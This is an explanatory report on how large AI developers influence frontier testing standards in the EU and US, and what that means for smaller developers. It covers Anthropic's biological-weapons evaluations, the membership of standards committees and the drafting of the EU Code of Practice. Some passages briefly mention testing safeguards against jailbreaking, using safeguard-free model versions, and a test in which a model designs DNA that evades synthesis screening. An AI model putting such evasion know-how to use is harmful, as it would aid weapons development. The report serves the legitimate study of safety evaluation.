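# Large AI developers' influence on frontier testing standards, and what it means for smaller developers

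## What frontier AI testing standards are and who writes them

Frontier AI testing standards are written rules for finding out whether the most capable general-purpose AI models can do things that would cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. They specify which abilities a developer should test for, how to run the tests, which results count as alarming and how to respond. The earliest were policies that developers wrote for themselves. Governments in Europe and the United States have since begun to turn the content of those policies into codes, standards and laws, and the developers with the most testing experience help write them.

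Those developers are mostly incumbents, meaning large firms that already sell frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The rules may also apply to smaller developers, which lack the staff or revenue to run a large safety-testing team. Some developers, large and small, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Whether the incumbents' role in writing the rules harms their rivals is disputed.

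### From a virology question to a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The example here is Anthropic's testing for biological weapons, with figures from the results it published in September 2026 for the model Claude Mythos 5.1.

Writing a testing standard starts with describing the harm, and Anthropic uses two descriptions for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new type of such weapon.

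The next tests are tasks related to the harm. One is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two American non-profits. It consists of multiple-choice questions with images. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any model score at or above that as notable.

Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that has gone through safety training refuses many questions about pathogens, and the score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make it refuse. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum lists testing such versions among common good practices, on the grounds that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals.

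Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the expert average. On two longer tasks, in which the model plans the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 mark Anthropic had set. In another test, the model must design DNA fragments that would evade screening by DNA synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for one pathogen in ten, and Anthropic doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

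Because such scores are not conclusive, Anthropic also had specialists work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model about level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts therefore disagreed by most of the scale on the part of the procedure that relies most on their judgement.

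The conclusion is also a judgement. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. An outside review by MCNAIR, *Review of the CB risk determination*, highlighted how much that finding depends on human-intensive evaluations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5, the company's subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

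Release depends on that determination. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that catch requests about biology and cybersecurity and, in Anthropic's own apps, pass them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted, went only to vetted partners. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could offer the model for other uses. The company kept the two-part arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

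A developer's evaluation pipeline consists of tasks, software, elicitation, experts, thresholds and reporting. Another competent team could have chosen differently at many points, for instance by measuring the model against the best expert instead of the average one. The pipeline also involves many outside organizations, and few smaller developers could assemble a similar group. The consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science worked with SecureBio on the long virology tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a design challenge that it had already tried on 57 human participants, and the firm Frontier Design Group ran a 16-hour exercise with five PhD biologists.

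The Frontier Model Forum describes three testing methods, from least to most demanding. A relative assessment compares a new model with one that testers have already examined, mostly on standard benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill whose absence, experts believe, holds attackers back. In a threat simulation, people act out a large part of an attack in a safe form, with and without the model. The Forum says a relative assessment is usually enough for a model below the frontier. Anthropic likewise skips some of its high-effort trials for models that do not push the frontier. How heavily a testing rule burdens a small firm therefore depends a good deal on whether the people who write it accept the cheaper relative assessment. The Forum mainly describes its own members' practices, though it allows that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions may be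 equally valid.

### Four kinds of rule

In its own safety framework, a developer states which abilities it regards as dangerous, when it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including firms well outside the top rank, such as Magic and Naver. (METR, a non-profit that tests other organisations' models, is a third-party assessor, meaning an outside body that tests a developer's models or audits its safety procedures.) A company can rewrite its framework when it likes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists changes that include a new version of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

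A code of practice is a set of commitments that a public authority has endorsed and that firms may sign. The most important one here is the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). Model providers helped shape the Code, and they can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Expert committees at recognised standards organisations write technical standards, agreeing on a text precise enough for a firm to follow and an auditor to check. Most standards are not legally binding by themselves. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, that firms can follow to show they comply with a law.

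Finally, a law binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can punish those who break it. Examples include the AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which makes a company's own document part of a legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California applies SB 53 will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

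### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice

Under European product law, legislators set essential requirements in general terms, and industry experts draft voluntary standards that spell out the detail. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes how the AI Act adopts this scheme for high-risk AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices.

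The European Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, their committees draft the standard, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's research centre, the standard brings a presumption of conformity only after this publication. This means that anyone who follows the harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the burden of proof moves to the public authority, which has to disprove conformity.

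The standard is voluntary, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, but using another method can be harder for a smaller developer. For example, if a standard for biological testing called for a trial with human experts, a smaller developer that believed an automated test would give the same answer could legally use that test instead. It would then have to persuade the regulator with its own argument, at its own expense and without knowing whether it would succeed, while a competitor that had followed the standard could point to it. Customers and insurers might also come to ask for the standard by name, since a certificate is easier to check than an argument, and then only firms that could afford to argue their own case would still have a choice. However, a standard that is cheap to follow can also help a small firm by giving it legal certainty that it could not get by paying lawyers.

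No harmonised standard for dangerous capability testing exists yet. Article 40 of the EU AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose AI models, so such a standard could provide it. But the Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, that all concern high-risk systems. Frontier models are covered instead by the Code, which provides no presumption of conformity because, according to the Commission, only harmonised standards can.

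### The bodies that write and test

Six bodies recur in the debate:

- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint committee of two European standards organisations that drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act.
- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
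- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models and researches their risks.
- The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large developers share and publish safety practices.

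Agreements between CEN and ISO allow Europe to adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission prefers to build on international work where it can. But ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has goals and definitions that differ from those of the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new European standard on quality management.

The British and American bodies rely on voluntary cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposed to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its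 British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and is not regularly publishing reports. According to two former officials, staff there were also recently asked to report informally to the White House. In this position, CAISSI will probably rely on the large developers for expertise. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Smaller developers who were not part of the discussions therefore could not have prepared for the tests.

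### Dilution and entrenchment

Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. The term covers two kinds of influence that affect small firms quite differently. Dilution weakens rules for everyone they cover, while entrenchment makes rules easier for incumbents to meet than for their rivals.

If incumbents persuade a code's drafters to drop a requirement for outside testing, they dilute the code. The public may be less safe, but a startup under the same code saves the tester's fee, and it may gain more than the incumbents do because the fee would have taken a larger share of its revenue. If incumbents instead persuade the drafters to require expert trials of a kind that the incumbents already run, they spend almost nothing extra, while a rival has to set up such trials from scratch. Lobbying can also do both at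 once, by cutting a demanding draft down to exactly what the incumbents already do. Every developer then has less to do than the draft required, but the incumbents still have an advantage over their rivals.

Much of the evidence on regulatory capture concerns the weakening of rules. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried chiefly about absent regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and in 13 they named advocacy. These informed opinions make it plausible that incumbents shape the rules, but they don't measure the effects on small competitors. Evidence that a large developer lobbied on a testing rule therefore doesn't establish that the rule harms smaller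 developers.

### What each side would have to show

Critics claim that incumbents' influence makes their own test procedures the norm, which burdens startups and open-weight developers. To establish this, they would need to trace a provision in the final text to an incumbent's proposal or practice and show that the provision applies to rivals. They would also need cost figures showing that compliance burdens rivals more than incumbents, and some reason to think that a cheaper test would have protected the public equally well. Without that reason, the extra cost might be necessary for adequate safety.

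Defenders of shared standards claim that common tests lower costs for firms that cannot build their own. AISI already offers a free playbook for building an evaluation platform, with links to open-source code for some components, but the availability of such tools does not show how much money they save. The claim needs support from examples of smaller developers that used shared tests, including what they spent compared with building their own and whether regulators accepted the results. It also needs evidence that smaller developers can get access to the tests, because holders of the most sensitive biological test questions have good reason to restrict them.

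## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards

Critics of the incumbents' influence often cite the membership of standards committees. Of these, outsiders have examined JTC 21 most closely, which mainly supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It does not write frontier capability tests, so its membership does not show who controls frontier testing. But if the Commission requests a harmonised standard for dangerous capability evaluations, a committee with the same procedure will probably write it, and large companies would have the same advantages there.

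### From proposal to publication

For a harmonised standard, the Commission's request serves as the proposal. CEN and CENELEC, the two private organisations that run JTC 21, are made up of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Once CEN and CENELEC accept the request, experts in JTC 21's five working groups draft the text.

Most experts get into a working group through a national body, which charges a membership fee. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One of them, Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each of them. The fees matter little to a multinational, while for everyone else the time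 required is probably a larger burden than the fees. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation called attending the meetings and consolidating the feedback a full-time job. Experts also typically pay for their own travel. One participant from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

Organizations that already have written material have an advantage when a standard is drafted. Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that a working group often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Companies send in their internal policies, and the closer the standard comes to a company's policy, the less that company has to change. If a working group took up biological testing, an incumbent could submit its own evaluation pipeline, including expert trials, as the first draft. A smaller developer without a pipeline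 would have to argue for each deletion and would need someone with the time to do it. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

Working groups look for consensus, so a company benefits from having many people in them. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. That is one anonymous account, but Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment from a colleague at the same company who represented a different country.

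CEN and CENELEC described the next steps in an annex to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Once a draft is complete, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment, and then cast a formal vote. The enquiry is the cheapest way for a smaller developer to take part, but it comes after the working group's members have made compromises that they have reasons not to reopen.

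Only national bodies vote. Each has a "mirror committee" that agrees on the national position, so a company with employees on several mirror committees can influence several votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the agreed national position, but may have had considerable influence on it. The EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups can attend JTC 21 but cannot vote.

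Before the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, it checks the standard against a list of criteria, two of which could protect smaller developers. Tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A standard that required every developer to employ its own team of virologists would be hard to reconcile with the second criterion. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after publication.

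### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list and got no answer. It then built its own by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles.

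This identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed over a quarter of them. The campaign group also could not confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership, but the sample may overstate the number of consultants, who sell their expertise and so gain more than civil servants do from advertising a committee seat. Even without consultants, company employees outnumber academics and civil society combined by 54 to 36.

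A few national committees publish their membership, which provides a useful check. Cynthia Kroet's Euronews article, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, put the industry share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Industry therefore probably holds about half the seats in JTC 21, or more.

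Employees of large technology companies make up a small part of the industry majority. The search found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, together about 8% of the sample. The report does not list anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields including telecoms and medical devices, and most of those firms had a single representative. Many of these firms presumably buy more AI than they build and would welcome strict testing by their suppliers. The claim that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21 rests mainly on the interviews and on the suspicion that those companies are also represented by some consultants, who do not have to disclose publicly who pays them.

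At first, the Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry represented the majority of participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that JTC 21 had clearly more experts from civil society than the committees for other product safety laws.

A year later the European Commission gave a different figure, based on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right, because the two exercises reached different people at different times, and "independents" may include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted with industry. But the Commission did not state how many experts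 had answered, and the results are on an internal platform that the public cannot access.

It also named Small Business Standards, the EU-funded body that represents small firms, as the leader of Working Group 2, which hosts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Large companies may still control JTC 21, but they do not chair this group, which is one of its most important.

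CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. They cited a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under such rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would name their clients, and the minutes and working documents would be public.

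The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter of 13 questions, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had earlier written that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how CEN and CENELEC produce them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court held that the Commission must monitor the standards organisations' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

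The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted the duty to monitor and said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025. It conceded very little on disclosure. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission publishes the reference, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. A smaller developer can read the finished standard, but by then it is too late to influence the drafting.

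The Commission also rejected applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21. Members of expert groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which a company that sells AI systems could not do, so the rule would exclude the engineers who know the most about the products. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a weaker one to publishing them, since publication would leave every expert in place.

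On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work but that important transparency issues remained, and asked for a meeting. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced.

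### From attendance to influence

A company with many people on a committee can still fail to get the text it wants. The clearest example at JTC 21 is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed for Europe to adopt it. They had an advantage because a Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the editor for the corresponding European item. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, and the expert feared that this would have let companies weigh people's rights against their own profits.

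The push failed. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. If the push had succeeded, it would mostly have diluted the standard, because every company would have had an easier rule to follow. But the dispute caused a delay of more than a year, which can hurt small firms more than large ones if they depend on the standard to find out what the law requires. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate but offered no proof.

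Other international texts have been more influential. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones, so a smaller developer that wants to change such a standard may have to take part in two committees. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of these editors worked for companies.

Researchers have also looked for capture in AI policy more widely. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, ten of the 17 experts also raised industry's influence over academic research, and nine raised its management of information. Interviews can uncover undocumented private channels, but they cannot establish how often companies use them. A 2026 study identified 27 patterns of capture in news coverage. That method can show which kinds of influence journalists report, but it will tend to miss committee work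 because reporters see lawsuits and public campaigns more easily than closed meetings.

Public comments, the subject of a November 2026 study, are useful because organisations write them in their own words. Comparing the comments with the final rule can show who got what they asked for, but it can't show that the comments were the reason, because officials may have reached the same view on their own.

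Evidence from a court case can reveal more, as in a US dispute over electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Around 1980 the code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the code permit its product too. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a majority at the annual meeting.

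Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, joined other steel interests in packing that meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and attendance. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

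Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which let the result stand because the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. Allied Tube argued that it had only tried to influence legislation, which American antitrust law generally permits. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against the company by seven votes to two. It reasoned that lobbying the association did not deserve the same protection as lobbying a legislature, because the association was a private body and some of its members had an economic interest in restraining competition.

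This is a pure case of entrenchment, because the steel makers had no new obligations while their rival lost access to customers. It also meets most of the conditions that critics of AI standards would have to meet. According to the court record, the decision resulted from the incumbents' money and recruits, and the four-vote margin leaves little doubt that they changed the outcome. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, which suggests that safety had not required excluding it completely.

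None of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees described a comparable vote at JTC 21, but outsiders would have trouble discovering one because the minutes and affiliations are confidential.

### Remedies for committees

One option is to cap the share of seats that a single interest can hold. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards organisations in the United States, has such a rule in its *Essential Requirements*. As a general criterion, no interest category should make up more than a third of the body that approves a safety standard, or a majority of the body that approves any other standard. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of JTC 21, company employees alone make up 38%.

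Such a cap would help smaller developers only if it treated them as a separate category. Otherwise a committee could fill the whole industry share with employees of Google and Microsoft and still comply. Applying the cap also depends on knowing whom each consultant represents, and it has to cover every stage at which someone can reject the text. In *Allied Tube*, an expert panel had approved the plastic conduit before the steel companies defeated it at the general meeting. In Europe the equivalent stage is the national vote, so balance within JTC 21 would achieve little if the mirror committees stayed as they are. The Environmental Coalition on Standards, ECOS (2025), has asked for alternatives to traditional voting, arguing that civil society will always have few representatives.

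Public funding helps cover the cost of taking part. According to the European Commission, the EU gives Small Business Standards about €1.65 million a year, the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000. These sums have to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. Small Business Standards' role in Working Group 2 suggests that the funding gives these groups some influence.

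It is less clear whether that influence helps smaller model developers. Most small businesses that AI standards affect will use models rather than train them, and a software firm that builds on someone else's model may want the developer to do as much testing as possible. The EU also counts only firms with fewer than 250 employees as small or medium-sized enterprises, so a developer with 400 could be unable to afford a full set of biological tests and still be too large for Small Business Standards to represent. The EU also offers grants to individual experts, which could partly fill this gap if people from such companies were eligible.

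The Commission could also write the rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to adopt "common specifications" if the standards organisations fail to deliver an adequate standard, and these can cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission was concerned about JTC 21's delays but had no plans to use this power. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

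Some groups would like the Commission to go much further. At a March 2026 hearing of the EESC, an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that the EU should stop outsourcing harmonised standards. He wants an accountable body with balanced representation to develop them, on the model of the US Access Board, which sets accessibility standards. ANEC prefers to keep the present system. *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* asks for a permanent assessment unit inside the Commission, with the Commission keeping final responsibility for checking standards against the law. *Common Specifications*, from the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, warns that common specifications raise an unresolved copyright problem, and that expanding their use before the EU has reformed the wider system could cause fragmentation.

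If the Commission wrote the specifications itself, there would be no packed vote or membership fee, but it would still need expertise, and large developers have much of the expertise in frontier testing. The Commission also consulted model providers on the Code, in workshops held specifically for them. As a public body, it can at least publish who advised it and what they proposed, which JTC 21 does not do.

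In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which Parliament and the member states still have to approve. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, academics and civil society, add transparency requirements, and guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. Small Business Standards and two other business associations welcomed these aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, but called for stronger representation of small firms.

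The Commission's proposal also aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, partly by making more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions. For frontier AI, the use of outside specifications could matter more than the number of committee seats, because the organisations best placed to supply a testing specification quickly are the large developers and bodies they fund, such as the Frontier Model Forum. If the EU adopted such a specification, smaller developers would also need a say in the body that wrote it, where the EU's participation rules might not apply.

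## How model providers shaped the EU code of practice

The EU's testing rules for frontier models are in a code of practice. The Commission organised the drafting itself instead of leaving it to a standards committee. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code from September 2024 to July 2025, with advice from about 1,000 participants. Outsiders can trace companies' influence better here than at JTC 21, because the drafts and some of the lobby papers are public.

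### The drafting process

The experts chaired and vice-chaired four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern general-purpose models of every size. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance for the most advanced models. The leaders of those three groups wrote the chapter that contains the testing rules, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

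Work on the code began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published the first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. It drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants had less than four weeks, including Christmas, to comment on the second draft, published on 19 December, and less than three weeks to comment on the third, published on 11 March 2025. The final text was due by 2 May but appeared on 10 July. The second draft ran to more than 60 pages, so a company with a policy department could respond in detail much more easily than a startup.

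Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) explained that the workshops were held because providers are the main addressees of the Code under Article 56 of the AI Act, and that they would let providers speak directly with the chairs in every drafting round. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The Commission promised to send high-level minutes to everyone else.

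The practical case for such meetings is that few people outside the large developers have run a full set of dangerous capability evaluations, and that a voluntary code achieves little if the companies it is meant for refuse to sign. Still, the workshops gave providers a chance that other participants lacked to explain, and perhaps to bargain.

### The evidence of privileged access

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and confidential lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees. About 350 other organisations took part only in the general meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or use a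 chat. They had to submit questions in advance on an online platform. Others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. Sources told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

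Wavestone, one of the consultants that supported the AI Office, received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was already working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, which could have given them some influence over what the drafters read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

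The Commission rejected the main charge. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had used the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of separate workshops. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

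The investigation shows that providers had better access than civil society. It offers much weaker evidence on whether incumbents had better access than smaller developers, because Mistral of France and SiloAI of Finland were invited to the same workshops as Google. Small firms that build on other companies' models, and startups that had not yet released a model, were most clearly at a disadvantage. Several of the investigation's sources were anonymous, and most of its examples concern copyright and fundamental rights, not dangerous capabilities.

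In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a non-profit. If they are right, those companies could have objected to a clause before smaller developers knew it existed. But their article is an opinion piece and cites no document or witness for this claim.

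Their account of the companies' bargaining power is easier to check. They argued that some officials had come to judge the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, so a company could press for changes by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. The same threat from a startup would have drawn little attention in Brussels.

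### What the final chapter requires a developer to test

The Safety and Security chapter applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier. Its drafters assumed that this would mean only 5 to 15 companies. The text, which is also available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires these companies to carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the EU market. They always have to cover four risks:

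- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

They also have to look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could happen, collects evidence from outside sources, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The chapter gives examples of tests but does not prescribe particular ones. The examples include question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Developers must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities.

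The conditions on how to test are more demanding. Results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model would behave outside the test. Elicitation must be at least "state of the art", matching both what the relevant attackers could achieve and the tools the model will have in actual products. If a developer relies on safeguards, it must test whether jailbreaking or further training can defeat them. Testers need expertise in both AI and the risk in question, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power and time. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

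The developer then compares the results with its own risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. By the day of release, the AI Office should normally have a Model Report with all the relevant results, a description of how the developer obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. A regulator can therefore check how a developer interprets its own tests, though the developer still chooses the tests and the thresholds.

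### External evaluation

The Code became weaker in some ways and stricter in others as the drafting went on. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found the third draft considerably diluted from the first and largely based on what companies already did. But the institute welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment.

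External evaluation is the clearest case of large providers not getting what they asked for. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required outside assessors for a given risk if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. In a note on this measure, the drafters reported that providers had called outside assessment onerous, pointed to the shortage of assessors, and feared that it would amount to pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release.

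The dispute continued after the third draft. The think tank interface (2025) argued that stringent third-party assessment was vital to the Code, while technology industry bodies called the requirement "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, took the providers' side. It proposed making external assessment optional and encouraging it only if a model posed new risks, the developer lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available.

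The drafters did not accept the lobby paper's proposal, which would have weakened the code. In the final chapter, independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

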